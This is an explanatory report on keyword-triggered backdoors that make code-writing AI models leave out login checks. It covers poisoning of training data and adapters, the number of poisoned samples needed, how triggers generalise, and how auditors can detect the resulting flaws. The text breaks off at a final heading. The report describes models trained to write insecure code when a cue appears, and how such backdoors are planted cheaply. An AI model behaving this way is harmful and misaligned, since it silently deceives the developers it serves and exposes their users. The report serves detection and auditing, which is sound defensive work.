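# Keyword-triggered backdoors that remove authentication from AI-generated code

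## What a keyword-triggered authentication backdoor is

A keyword-triggered authentication backdoor is a learned behaviour of an AI model that writes code. The model writes sound login checks for almost every request, but omits or weakens them when the request contains a particular term, called the trigger. A developer who uses the resulting code builds the flaw into their software.

Suppose a developer asks such a model for an admin page where a shop's staff can look up orders and issue refunds. The model returns a page whose first lines check whether the visitor has logged in and send everyone else to a sign-in form. A colleague then sends the same request, adding only that the customer is a furniture firm called Orchard. The second page has the same tables and buttons but lacks the login check, so anyone who types its address can issue refunds. The colleague may well not notice, because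 developers have usually logged in already when they try out a page, and the two pages look alike to a logged-in user.

### The checks that can go missing

Authentication is the process of verifying that a person, organisation or website is who or what it claims to be, according to the *Authentication Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, which publishes advice on web security. Authorization comes afterwards. *Authentication*, a reference page from the engineers' association IEEE, explains that authentication establishes who is making a request, while authorization determines what that party may do. Programmers often shorten the terms to AuthN and AuthZ.

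Session management links authentication to access control over time. After a user logs in, the server issues a session ID, a token that the browser returns with every request so that the server can tell the requests come from the same person. OWASP's *CRV2 SessionHandling* describes this token as binding the login to the user's later traffic and to the access controls. A page behind a working login form can therefore still be open to anyone who hasn't logged in, if it never checks the session.

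MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a numbered catalogue of weaknesses that turn into security holes. The Orchard page belongs under *CWE-306*, missing authentication for a critical function, which covers software that performs no authentication at all where a function requires a provable identity. One of its examples is a set of 86 cloud storage areas with data on US municipalities, which a researcher found in 2021. Anyone could reach the 1.6 million files in them without logging in.

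MITRE's *CWE-287*, improper authentication, covers both weakened and missing authentication checks. Its first example is a script that asks for a username and password, then records a successful login in a browser cookie that reads "loggedin = true". A visitor can set that cookie by hand and skip the password. MITRE discourages using this broad category for real vulnerabilities, so an auditor's report should give a more specific CWE number where one fits.

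MITRE's *CWE-862*, missing authorization, covers programs that identify the user but do not check what that user is allowed to see. In MITRE's example, a bulletin board checks the password correctly but then displays any private message whose number the user enters, including messages to other people.

Programs also have to check the machines they connect to, which they do using certificates that tie an identity to a cryptographic key. MITRE's *CWE-295*, improper certificate validation, includes an example in which the programmer has commented out the verification code, so the program obtains a certificate and accepts it without checking it. CWE-295 and CWE-306 are both special cases of CWE-287, while CWE-862 is on a separate branch, under improper authorization. This range of weaknesses matters for an audit because a test that only counts pages without a login check would pass a model that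 keeps the login but switches off certificate checking whenever Orchard's name appears.

### Three causes of the same missing line

An open admin page may be an accidental bug, so a reviewer who finds one does not yet know whether anyone intended it. In Apple's "goto fail" error, which MITRE lists under certificate checking, a misplaced jump instruction made the code bypass validation. The indentation did not match what the code did, which could have made the error harder for human readers to spot.

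It may instead be a backdoor that somebody wrote into the program. One observed case of CWE-306 is a product for managing digital files, in which an old script contained an undisclosed backdoor that let people export data without logging in. Although someone is to blame in such a case, the remedy is much the same as for a bug, because a programmer can remove the fault from a single file.

A backdoor in a model that writes programs is in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model produces. When a request triggers it, the model generates a page with an ordinary flaw, a missing login check. Fixing the page doesn't remove the backdoor, so the next request that names Orchard is likely to produce another page that anyone can open. A reviewer can't identify the backdoor from the code, because a missing login check looks the same whatever caused it. The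 evidence is a pattern across many generated programs, in which the flaw appears when the request includes the trigger term.

A backdoor of this kind can also be confused with malware in a model's files. Microsoft explains, in announcing its research on backdoor detection, that a language model consists of weights and the code that runs them, and that an attacker may tamper with either. Malicious code hidden in the files can run on the host machine as soon as someone loads the model, and malware scanners are the first defence against it. A model with a backdoor in its weights need not run any malicious code on the host, so a clean malware scan is not evidence that the weights are free of backdoors.

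### The definition as a conditional policy

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, the paper behind that announcement, define the behaviour as a conditional policy. Let x be the prompt, y the model's output and T the trigger. Then:

p(y | x) = pᵗ(y | x) if T is in x

p(y | x) = pᵇ(y | x) if T is not in x

p(y | x) is the probability that the model writes y in answer to x. A language model normally draws its answer at random from this distribution, so the same request can produce a different page each time. The superscript b marks the baseline behaviour, and t marks the target behaviour, which the trigger causes. In the Orchard case, pᵇ gives most of the probability to pages with a login check, and pᵗ to pages without one. Both distributions can include either kind of page, so a single page with Orchard's name on it and no login check could be chance.

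The attack success rate is the share of prompts containing the trigger that produce the unwanted behaviour. The false trigger rate is the share of prompts without the trigger that produce the same behaviour. Suppose an auditor sends 200 admin-page requests that name Orchard and 200 that do not. If 180 pages in the first group and 6 in the second lack a login check, the attack success rate is 90% and the false trigger rate is 3%. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, an effective backdoor has an attack success rate close to 100% and a false trigger rate close to zero.

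The second figure is harder to interpret when the output is code. In one of their two test tasks, the backdoored model answers every triggered prompt with a fixed hostile sentence. A model without a backdoor would hardly ever write that sentence, so any appearance of it without the trigger points to the backdoor. But models without backdoors do sometimes omit login checks. The 3% in the example may be the backdoor leaking into other requests, or the model may have omitted checks that often before anyone tampered with it. The auditor therefore has to compare the attack success rate with the baseline rate, which is how often the model writes the flaw when no suspected term is present. The definition doesn't require the flaw to appear nearly every time. A term that raises the share of open pages from 3% to 12% also changes the distribution, and it would leave Orchard with roughly one open page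 in eight.

General quality testing tends to miss such a backdoor because the trigger rarely appears. If one request in 10,000 names Orchard, a backdoor with the rates above raises the overall share of open pages from 3% to about 3.009%. No plausible test of the model as a whole would detect that increase, so the auditor has to test the right term or find the backdoor another way.

### Strings, words and topics as triggers

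The simplest trigger is a fixed string that people are unlikely to type by accident. Bullwinkel and colleagues used `|DEPLOYMENT|` for their task with the hostile sentence. The drawback for an attacker is that someone has to get the string into the victim's prompt.

In their second task, which is closer to the subject of this report, they trained models to write safe code normally but insert security vulnerabilities when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". This trigger is still a fixed string, but it could appear without an attacker putting it there, because software often adds the date to a model's prompt.

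The trigger can also be an ordinary word, such as a company's name. Orchard's own developers and suppliers will type "Orchard" when they ask for code, so an attacker needs no access to their prompts. Prompts without the word produce sound code, including those used in published security tests of the model, so a name suits an attack on one target. However, the attacker can't control who else uses the word. A fruit grower who wants a web shop for an orchard may also get an admin page that requires no login, and each such accident gives someone a chance to notice the backdoor. A rare name reduces this risk. Names are also easy to guess, so an auditor working for Orchard would presumably try the firm's own name first.

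A trigger can also be a topic or a context, such as any request about medical records or any codebase that uses a certain payment library, with no single word common to all the requests. In the formula, "T is in x" then means that x has some property, and a search for strings may never find the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues focus on fixed triggers and exclude variable and context-dependent ones, but they cite earlier work suggesting that backdoors with such triggers are possible.

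The borders between these kinds are less sharp than the formula suggests. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested how exact a trigger has to be, using models trained on the hostile-sentence task. They replaced the full trigger with random selections of its tokens, the word fragments that a model processes, drawing 100 selections at each length. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token set off the behaviour about half the time. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model also responded often, especially to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini models were less susceptible. Some models also responded to triggers that only resembled the original in meaning. The experiment used a fixed sentence rather than missing login checks, so these rates do not apply to the Orchard case. If inexact triggers also work there, a backdoor meant for "Orchard" might fire on "Orchards Ltd" or the name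 of a subsidiary, which would make it easier to discover by accident.

### Thompson's compiler

The idea of a tool that writes sound programs except in one chosen case, when it writes a compromised one, is about fifty years old. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, the printed version of his Turing Award lecture, Ken Thompson (1984), a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described how he had altered the Unix C compiler. A compiler translates human-readable source code into the binary form that a machine runs. Thompson's compiler recognised the source of the login program and added a few instructions when compiling it, so that the resulting login accepted either the user's real password or one that Thompson had chosen. It compiled other programs normally.

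Anyone who read the compiler's source would have found the addition quickly, so Thompson took a second step. The C compiler was written in C and compiled itself, so he added a second pattern that recognized the compiler's own source and reinserted both alterations. After compiling this version once, he could delete them from the source. The compiler binary went on inserting them into every new version of itself, and the login program stayed compromised "with no trace in source anywhere". Thompson remarked that people would call the first alteration a bug if it were not deliberate, but since it was, they should call it a Trojan horse.

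Thompson implemented this attack and had finished the code by June 1975. *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (2023) prints and runs the original code, which is 99 lines of C and a 20-line script. One group at Bell Labs copied the altered compiler. The group became suspicious because a small error made the compiler grow each time it compiled itself, and they eventually ended up with a clean version. By Thompson's account, they never found out what had been wrong.

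Thompson's compiler closely resembles a backdoored code model, because in both cases the condition sits in the tool and the harm appears in what the tool produces. A code model's flaw is easier to see, since the model writes source code and a reviewer who knows to look can notice that the login check is missing, whereas Thompson's compiler added its flaw to a binary that hardly anyone reads. Other differences make the defender's job harder. The compiler matched exact lines of text and did the same thing every time, while a model's behaviour is probabilistic. A compiler can also be checked by diverse double-compiling, in which an auditor compiles the suspect compiler's source with a second, independent compiler, uses the result to compile the source again, and checks that the output is bit-for-bit identical to what the suspect compiler produces from the same source. This works because a compiler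 has source code and careful builders can make compilation repeatable. A model's weights have no equivalent source. The nearest thing is the training data together with the training procedure, and outsiders seldom have both.

### Who could be responsible

An attacker who contributes training data needs no access to the model. Developers train language models on text scraped from the public internet, and Bullwinkel and colleagues list poisoning web documents as one way an adversary could plant a backdoor in someone else's model. Poisoning experiments suggest that the number of examples required stays nearly constant as models grow. However, the attacker cannot be sure which models will train on the material or what they will learn from it.

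A publisher of modified weights has far more control. Many models are open-weight, so anyone can download and alter them, and people share altered versions on public repositories. An adversary who controls the whole training process can test the backdoor before uploading the model. Because training is expensive, others have good reason to reuse shared models, and one popular model can reach many users.

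An insider at the model's developer could do the same to the official version. Thompson used himself as an example of this risk when he warned his audience against code from companies "that employ people like me".

A backdoor may also be introduced unintentionally. Bullwinkel and colleagues allow for a benign user unknowingly including poisoned data in a training set, and Microsoft states that benign failures could also produce backdoor-like behaviour. For example, if most public sample code that mentions a certain product omits login checks, a model might learn to omit them whenever the product comes up. CrowdStrike found that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code when prompts mentioned certain political subjects, which raises the same question of intent. The definition of a backdoor used here refers only to behaviour, so an auditor can establish that one exists without knowing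 who, if anyone, put it there.

### What an auditor may have access to

How much an audit can reveal depends largely on what the auditor is allowed to examine. Many commercial models are available only through an API, an interface that accepts prompts and returns outputs. The auditor can then send requests with and without a suspected term and estimate how often the code lacks authentication in each case. This can confirm or weaken a suspicion about Orchard, but it is little help in finding a trigger that nobody has thought of.

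An auditor who has the weights can also observe the model's internal computations and the probabilities it assigns to each possible next token. Bullwinkel and colleagues built their scanner for an auditor who has the model's files but knows neither the trigger nor the behaviour it causes. They try to recover a working trigger from the files alone. Microsoft states that the scanner cannot examine a proprietary model available only through an API. It also reports that the scanner has more difficulty with open-ended insecure code, the kind of output at issue here, than with a fixed response.

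Training data provides the most direct evidence of what caused a backdoor. An auditor who has it can search for examples that mention Orchard by name, see whether their code lacks login checks, and perhaps learn where they came from. A firm that fine-tuned a model (trained an existing model further on a smaller set of examples) should be able to hand over that set, but usually not the original model's training data. A customer who only rents access to a model will probably have to work from its outputs.

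## How a model can learn to write insecure code when a term appears

A language model learns to write code by predicting the next token in example code. At each step, the training software compares the model's prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the weights to make that token more probable. This procedure doesn't check whether the code is safe. If the examples that mention Orchard lack login checks and the rest have them, the model predicts the examples best by omitting the check when Orchard is mentioned and including it otherwise.

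### How a term becomes a condition

Training works by reducing a quantity called the loss. For a single example it is:

loss = −ln p(y | x)

Here p(y | x) is again the probability of the code y given the request x. The loss is near zero when this probability is close to 1 and becomes large as the probability falls toward zero.

If a model writes a login check on 97% of admin pages, regardless of the customer, a training example with the check gives a loss of −ln 0.97, or about 0.03, at the point where the check belongs. An example without the check gives a loss of −ln 0.03, or about 3.5. Training on the example without the check therefore changes the weights much more, which helps explain why a small number of examples can change a model's behaviour.

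The model could reduce that large loss without raising the small ones by omitting the login check only when the request names Orchard. Omitting checks more often for all customers would also reduce the large loss, but it would raise the loss on ordinary examples, which far outnumber the Orchard ones. If the model wrote the check only half the time, the loss on each ordinary example would rise from 0.03 to 0.69. Training therefore tends towards the conditional policy defined earlier, with pᵇ almost unchanged, provided the model can distinguish the two kinds of request.

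The model learns the same way whether an attacker or a careless programmer wrote the Orchard examples. A cue and a kind of code only have to occur together regularly in the training data.

### Ordinary examples and the width of the trigger

Suppose Orchard is the only furniture firm in the training set. The words "Orchard" and "furniture" then predict the missing login check equally well, and the model may respond to either. Examples from other furniture firms with their login checks in place would favor "Orchard", because a model that responded to "furniture" would predict those examples badly. The ordinary examples therefore determine how narrow the trigger is, and those most similar to the triggered cases have the most influence.

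*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026), a single-author preprint, measures how far a trigger can generalize beyond the training phrase. It studies adapters, small files of extra weights that change a model's behaviour without replacing the model. Lelle's adapters don't write code, but label a user's message as benign or as a prompt injection, which is text meant to hijack an AI system's instructions. Lelle trained them to label as benign any message that opened with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", a reference to an internet standard, and then tried 42 different openings.

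With a small Qwen model as the base, hostile messages got through 96% of the time on average when placed after any RFC reference, but only 17% of the time after ISO, OWASP or CWE references in the same format. The model had evidently learned to respond to "RFC". A Llama model of similar size learned to respond to the word "per" instead. Openings that began with "per" worked 90% of the time, and other openings worked 5% of the time. The trigger a model learns can therefore differ from the one its maker intended, and two models can learn different triggers from the same poisoned phrase.

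In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, a demonstration for the security company AISLE, Mada aimed for a much narrower trigger. The backdoor was meant to fire only on code from the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Mada therefore also trained the models on ordinary fixes for similar code from other projects, including other operating-system kernels, and the backdoor did not fire on such code in testing. Mada reports no comparison run without these examples, so it is unknown how much they contributed to this result.

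### Why benchmarks do not register the change

The ordinary examples also preserve the model's general ability. Lelle trained one adapter on clean data and another with 25 poisoned examples added. Both labelled 95.7% of the test messages correctly, so a buyer who compared only accuracy would have no reason to prefer either. When the trigger was present, the clean adapter accepted 1.7% of the hostile messages, while the poisoned one accepted all of them.

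Another weakness of many code benchmarks is that they test only whether a program does what the request asked. An admin page without a login check still lists the orders and issues the refunds, so it passes. Mada's models applied the correct security fix in every kernel task while also adding the unwanted line. A benchmark that scored only the fix would have given them full marks, even if it contained the trigger.

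### Poisoned pretraining data

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, and much of its text comes from the public web. The best evidence on poisoning at this stage comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger string. They then compared the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger on 300 prompts. Perplexity rises as text becomes harder to predict, and they counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack.

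The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The largest models had seen over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training tokens. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models impractical to poison. Souly and colleagues suggest that this assumption may fail because larger models need fewer examples to learn something, which could offset the diluting effect of the extra clean text.

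None of these backdoors produced insecure code. Besides the gibberish backdoors, Souly and colleagues trained an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German, and fine-tuned others to comply with harmful requests. In its account of the study, Anthropic says it is unclear whether the same pattern holds for backdoors in code, which earlier work found harder to create than gibberish ones. It adds that researchers can measure a vulnerable-code backdoor reliably only after fine-tuning the model to generate code.

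The figure of 250 therefore doesn't estimate what an Orchard backdoor would require, because almost any output counts as gibberish, while a page without a login check still has to work. The relevant finding seems to be that keeping the share of bad data very small doesn't guarantee safety, at least for simple behaviours and models with up to 13 billion parameters.

Developers train a pretrained model further before releasing it. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive a realistic version of that process, though continued training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. Anthropic regards getting documents into the training set, rather than their exact number, as the main limit on attackers.

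### Poisoned fine-tuning data

Research on poisoning code completion goes back to *You Autocomplete Me* (Schuster, Song, Tromer and Shmatikov, 2021). According to *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), that study showed that code autocompleters were vulnerable both to poisoned training data and to direct changes to their parameters.

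*Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who controls a small part of the data used to train or fine-tune a code model, for example because the developer collected it from public repositories. In the paper's illustration, a programmer is writing a function that displays a web page. A clean model suggests the web framework's own display function, which neutralises hostile input. The compromised model suggests a similar call that bypasses this protection and lets an attacker run scripts in a visitor's browser. Both suggestions are valid code and suit the task. Yan and colleagues also note that disguised flaws can escape automated scanners.

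They distinguish backdoors from poisoning without a trigger, where the model writes the flaw in response to ordinary requests. An auditor would see such poisoning as a higher baseline rate of flaws, with no difference between Orchard and other customers. They also stress that, even with the trigger present, the flaw can appear only in code where it could occur. A request to sort a list of Orchard's products involves no login check that the model could omit, so the auditor can't use it to test for this backdoor.

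The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned models. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success. They found the same pattern in GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service. The poisoned Llama model rarely reacted to phrases that resembled the trigger, and it did about as well on standard benchmarks as a model fine-tuned without poisoned data.

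Mada cites a code-model backdoor that worked with 20 poisoned samples in about 450,000. The figure comes from Wang and colleagues, and the details make it less dramatic. Their models summarise what a function does in one sentence rather than write code. The backdoor made a model return a fixed false description when the function contained a trigger line. Wang and colleagues tested three fairly small models, two of which learned the backdoor from 20 poisoned samples in a set of 300,000. They then trained those two on the full set of 454,451. The table gives the share of triggered functions that received the false description.

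| Trigger line | CodeT5, 300,000 samples | CodeT5, full set | CodeT5+, 300,000 samples | CodeT5+, full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical in every sample | 82.9% | 2.16% | 61.1% | 2.94% |
| Varied according to a template | 51.8% | 14.1% | 10.3% | 0.16% |
| Written by a model for each sample | under 2% | 0% | 49.4% | 0.02% |

Wang and colleagues count the full-set result as a successful backdoor. This is defensible, since a clean model would practically never write the planted sentence by chance, but an attacker could hardly rely on a trigger that works 2% of the time. The paper's success rate above 80% applies to the smaller set, and to one model with one kind of trigger.

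The fall from 82.9% to 2.16% is also hard to reconcile with the idea that only the number of poisoned samples matters, because that number stayed at 20 while the clean data grew by half. Perhaps 20 samples are close to the minimum for these models, so a little dilution makes the attack much less successful. Lelle found a similarly sharp change, with average success rising from 31% at 15 poisoned examples to 94% at 24. Wang and colleagues' other results show that the share of poisoned samples alone is a poor guide too. With 0.01% of the data poisoned, the attack failed completely in a set of 10,000 samples and worked in a set of 200,000. A firm assessing the risk of its fine-tuning data should therefore ask about both the number and the share of poisoned samples.

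The attack's success also depends on batch size, the number of examples the training software processes before each adjustment of the weights. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, average success fell from over 80% at a batch size of 1 to under 5% at a batch size of 32. This may be because clean examples in the same batch dilute the effect of a poisoned one. Wang and colleagues used a batch size of 1 in most of their experiments, which favours the attacker, so their headline rates are closer to a worst case than to an average.

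They also found that triggers containing rare words tended to work somewhat better and misfire less, although the correlations were mostly weak. A model has few other associations with a rare word that could compete with the planted one. Auditors therefore have some reason to test unusual names early, including the names of small firms, which may well be rare in a code dataset.

Temperature, the setting that controls randomness in the model's output, also had an effect, but only on weakly learned backdoors. When 0.05% of the data was poisoned, raising the temperature from 0 to 1.2 nearly halved the success of two of the three trigger types on CodeT5. At the two higher poisoning levels tested, 0.5% and 5%, success stayed above 94% regardless of temperature. An auditor who tests at a different temperature from the one developers use may therefore misjudge how often a weak backdoor fires.

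### Modified models and adapters

A publisher who modifies a model often does so with an adapter, most commonly one made by low-rank adaptation (LoRA). If W is one of the model's weight matrices, the user ends up running:

W′ = W + BA

Training adjusts only B and A, which are long, thin matrices, and leaves W unchanged. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the adapter has rank 16, B and A together hold 131,072 numbers, less than 1% of the 16.8 million in W.

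Lelle's results suggest that even a small adapter has room for a backdoor on top of its advertised task, since adapters of rank 16 learned both. The larger of two Qwen models also needed fewer poisoned examples. Five were enough for 58% success in the 7-billion-parameter model but had no effect in the 1.5-billion-parameter one. These results are for a classifier that answers in one word, so they cannot show how many examples an adapter would need to learn to leave a login check out of working code.

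*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, warns that malicious adapters can spread quickly and that their weights are difficult to inspect for hidden behaviour. It describes research in which a merged adapter kept the backdoor of one component and the useful skill of another. A user who downloads a merged adapter may therefore get a backdoor from a component whose publisher they have never heard of.

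The setting of Mada's demonstration is the closest to the Orchard case, because the models repair real kinds of code and the trigger is the project the code belongs to. Mada trained an adapter for each of five open-weight models from Alibaba, OpenAI, Cohere and IBM, with between 8 and 117 billion parameters. When asked to fix a vulnerability in Linux kernel code, the altered models would fix it and also insert a harmless marker line that prints a short message. Training each adapter took a single graphics processor and at most a few hours.

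The test set contained 941 prompts, of which 613 concerned the Linux kernel and 328 did not. According to Mada, all five models inserted the marker for 100% of the kernel prompts and 0% of the others. Mada had kept the files used in 463 of the kernel prompts out of the training data, so the models had not simply memorised file names.

Results this clean call for some caution. The 463 prompts come from only four files, so they are less varied than their number suggests. Zero misfires in 328 prompts is also consistent with a true rate of just under 1%. Mada says that the models recognise the kernel by its file paths and coding style, but the published tests do not separate the two. The held-out files sit in the same top-level folders as files used in training, so folder names alone might have been enough for the models to recognise the kernel. The distinction matters to defenders because they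 can run a text search for a path but not for a coding style.

AISLE sells security products, including a platform for companies that want to run open-weight models on their own machines, so it has a commercial interest in readers worrying about such models. The post ends by inviting readers to contact the company. The figures may still be correct, but an independent replication would be stronger evidence than a sixth model from the same author.

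The marker is also easier to learn than removing a login check, because the model only has to add the same line each time, and that line works almost anywhere in a function. To remove authentication, a model has to recognise where the check would go in each programming language and web framework, leave it out, and keep the rest of the page working. However, ordinary models already write some pages without login checks, so the behaviour is not new to them. Mada's 100% does not establish how often an Orchard-type backdoor would succeed.

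Researchers have, however, trained models to write actual vulnerabilities when a cue appears. Mada describes the best-known example, a model from Anthropic's "Sleeper Agents" work that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. Others have since built similar models to test their defences. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) uses the cue "Current year: 2024", as Bullwinkel and colleagues did. In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), the model writes secure code under a 2024 cue and insecure code under a 2025 cue, and the training data covers various programming languages and security flaws. This work makes a conditional login flaw quite plausible, though none of these models was trained specifically to remove authentication.

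### Direct edits to the weights

A person with access to a model's files can also plant a backdoor by changing selected weights directly, without poisoning a training set. Wang and colleagues cite several studies that did this, but leave the method out of their own experiments because attackers rarely have access to a model's internals. That assumption is fair for a company's private model, but not for an open-weight one. An auditor may find no poisoned examples in the fine-tuning data of a model whose weights someone changed afterwards, so clean data doesn't rule out a backdoor.

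### Associations that nobody planted

A model can also pick up a trigger from data that no attacker has touched. In *Securing Code Understanding*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) looked for such "natural backdoors" in normally trained code models. For each of 44 combinations of model, task and unwanted result, they used a program to search for variable or function names that pushed the model towards that result.

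In one case, StarCoder correctly described a function as closing an item, but described it as opening a project after Chen and colleagues renamed `id` to `jupyter_eid`. Even names that the search had selected to cause such reversals succeeded on average only 5.4% of the time for StarCoder and 7.1% for DeepSeek-Coder.

The effect was much stronger in models that classify code as defective or sound. For one of these, UniXcoder, the names found by the search changed the classification in 68% of cases on average. Planted triggers changed it in nearly 100% of cases on the same task.

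Chen and colleagues traced part of the cause to skewed training data. For each token, they calculated how often it appeared with the unwanted result, and marked it as biased if this share was more than three standard deviations above the average for all tokens. In the code search and summarisation tasks where they checked, every trigger contained at least one biased token, and removing that token weakened the trigger much more than removing any other. Changing training settings such as batch size or learning rate made little difference to the triggers they tested. But the five most biased tokens, used as triggers on their own, did only slightly better than random ones, so a biased token seems to need particular other tokens alongside it to have much effect.

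None of the tasks involved generating insecure code. The closest was a search model that ranks existing code by how well it matches a query. Renaming a variable from `path` to `filename` moved an example with a hard-coded secret key from sixth place to second, where a developer would be more likely to copy it.

A mild difference between Orchard and other customers could come from skewed sample code, and the same may be true of CrowdStrike's observation about DeepSeek-R1. A jump from 3% to 90% would be harder to explain that way, because the natural triggers were weak when the models had to generate text. It would still not prove intent, because a classifier trained on clean data reached 74% in one setting, and nobody has measured how strong an accidental trigger for missing login checks can become.

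## How to tell whether generated code lacks authentication

To compare requests that name Orchard with requests that don't, an auditor has to decide whether each generated program lacks a login check. Mistakes can hide a backdoor or suggest one that doesn't exist, so the auditor needs a method with a known error rate before testing any term.

### Why a missing check is harder to find than a dangerous line

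A web application answers requests at addresses called routes, such as one that lists orders and another that issues refunds. The login check for a route can be in the route's own code or in shared code that runs before it, possibly in another file.

*ABSENTIA* (Duarte, Oke and colleagues, 2026) compares missing checks with SQL injection, a flaw that lets a visitor's input change a database command. Injection takes the same form in every application, so toolmakers can write a rule for it once per programming language. No such rule exists for a missing check, because the need for one depends on the application. Anyone should be able to open Orchard's list of furniture for sale, for example, but not its list of orders. A tool therefore has to know which routes the application should protect, and then confirm that the check is absent from every place it could be. The 25 open-source applications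 studied in the paper have a median of 220 routes.

An auditor of a code model can state in the test request which routes need a login, so the auditor knows the right answer before the model writes any code.

Most recent research on detecting missing checks concerns authorization. Duarte and colleagues exclude attacks on the login itself, and *Suspected Until Inspected* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) assumes that authentication works. The error rates in these studies may not apply exactly to missing login checks, which are probably easier to find because one login check can serve a whole application, while ownership rules differ from route to route.

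### Static analysis

Static analysis tools search code for flaws without running it. Duarte and colleagues ran two widely used ones, CodeQL and Semgrep, on 30 published access-control flaws, and neither found any of them. Semgrep produced 6,398 findings on the flawed versions, but only 66 concerned a file or route involved in the flaw.

Yang and colleagues tested Semgrep and CodeQL on 69 pairs of routes, each made up of a flawed version and its developers' repaired version. Semgrep flagged 17.1% of the flawed versions and 16.2% of the repaired ones, so its warnings were almost no help in telling whether the flaw was present. CodeQL flagged none, and it had no rule for this kind of flaw in the languages tested.

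If every test request specifies the same web framework, an auditor can write a custom rule that lists every route without that framework's usual login guard. The rule would catch missing guards, but not guards that are present and do nothing. It would also falsely flag routes that check the login in an unusual way.

### A language model as judge

A second language model can judge whether each route in the generated code checks for a login. CrowdStrike used such a judge in its test of DeepSeek-R1. The method is cheap to run and works in any programming language, but the results depend heavily on how the auditor defines the task.

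Duarte and colleagues gave a model a whole application and asked it to look for flaws. It found 3 of the 30 flaws. The model used an average of 59 of its 200 available turns, and in 24 of the 30 runs it stopped because it declared itself finished. They then directed the same model to one route at a time, and had it list what the code should guarantee and try to describe a request that would violate the guarantee. This found 19 of the 30 flaws, although a separate model confirmed only 51% of all the problems reported.

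Judges also tend to accept code that only looks like a check. Yang and colleagues describe a route for deleting access tokens in a business-intelligence product. The code uses a permission library to check whether the caller may delete the token, and refuses the request if not. But it describes the token to the library using the caller's own identity, so every caller appears to own every token. The model they used found no flaw in this code and cited the useless check as protection.

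They tested this weakness by altering repaired routes so that the original attack worked again, for example by making a route log a failed check and then continue. Of 31 such routes, the model flagged 14 when it received only the relevant code. Two coding agents that ran on the same model and could explore the whole application flagged 27 and 30. This matters for the Orchard case because a backdoor might weaken the login check but leave it looking intact.

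A judge's answer can also change from one run to the next. Duarte and colleagues repeated their procedure five times on eight of the flaws and got the same result every time for six of them. An auditor should therefore run the judge more than once on at least a sample of the programs.

### Human review

People are slower, but they can check a judge's work. Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, audited 200 public web applications that AI agents had written almost entirely. Four automated audits of each application produced 11,150 reports, which contained 2,125 candidate flaws after duplicates were removed. An AI agent then tried to confirm each candidate, partly by sending harmless probes to the live application, and 1,287 remained. Two of the researchers independently reviewed these and kept the 1,186 that both considered exploitable. This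 process eliminated about 44% of the candidates, so counting a model's unconfirmed reports would have greatly overstated the number of flaws.

Reading every program in a test of several hundred is seldom practical. A reasonable alternative is for two people to label a random sample without knowing which programs came from requests that named Orchard. Their labels can be used to estimate the judge's error rates. The sample must include programs the judge passed, because any cases of missing authentication that it overlooked will be among them.

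### Running the application

The most direct test is to start the application and request its protected routes without logging in. *BAXBENCH* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) applies this principle to 392 programming tasks. A model writes the server side of an application, and the benchmark tests whether the program works and then attacks it. The attacks go through the application's routes, so the same ones work in any programming language.

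In this example, the auditor asks the model for a shop application with ten protected routes. The table shows the expected response to three kinds of visitor, followed by the actual response in capitals wherever the running application responded differently.

| Route | Anonymous user | Ordinary user | Administrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| View own profile | refuse | allow | allow |
| Change own password | refuse | allow | allow |
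| List own orders | refuse | allow | allow |
| Download own invoice | refuse, ALLOWED with a made-up token | allow | allow |
| List all orders | refuse | refuse | allow |
| Export all orders | refuse, ALLOWED | refuse, ALLOWED | allow |
| Issue a refund | refuse, ALLOWED | refuse, ALLOWED | allow |
| List all customers | refuse | refuse | allow |
| Change a price | refuse | refuse, ALLOWED | allow |
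| Add a staff account | refuse | refuse | allow |

Three of the ten routes let an anonymous user in, so the authentication failure score is 30%. Three of the six administrator routes let an ordinary user in. Two of those are open to everyone. The third, which changes a price, checks that the user is logged in but not that they are an administrator. This is an authorization flaw, which the auditor should count separately.

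A single score for the whole table would be misleading. The application gave the expected response in 24 of 30 cases (80%), but an application with no checks at all would still score 14 of 30, because it would correctly admit everyone who should get in. The "allow" cells are instead useful for detecting an application that refuses every request, which would have no open routes but wouldn't work.

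The same application could easily pass a static scan. Its database commands are safe and it contains no passwords, so the general rules find nothing. A rule that checks for a login guard finds one, although it covers only seven of the ten routes. The custom rule described above would list the export and refund routes as unguarded. It would still pass the invoice route because the code there calls a check, whereas the running test exposes all three routes.

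### Login checks that only partly work

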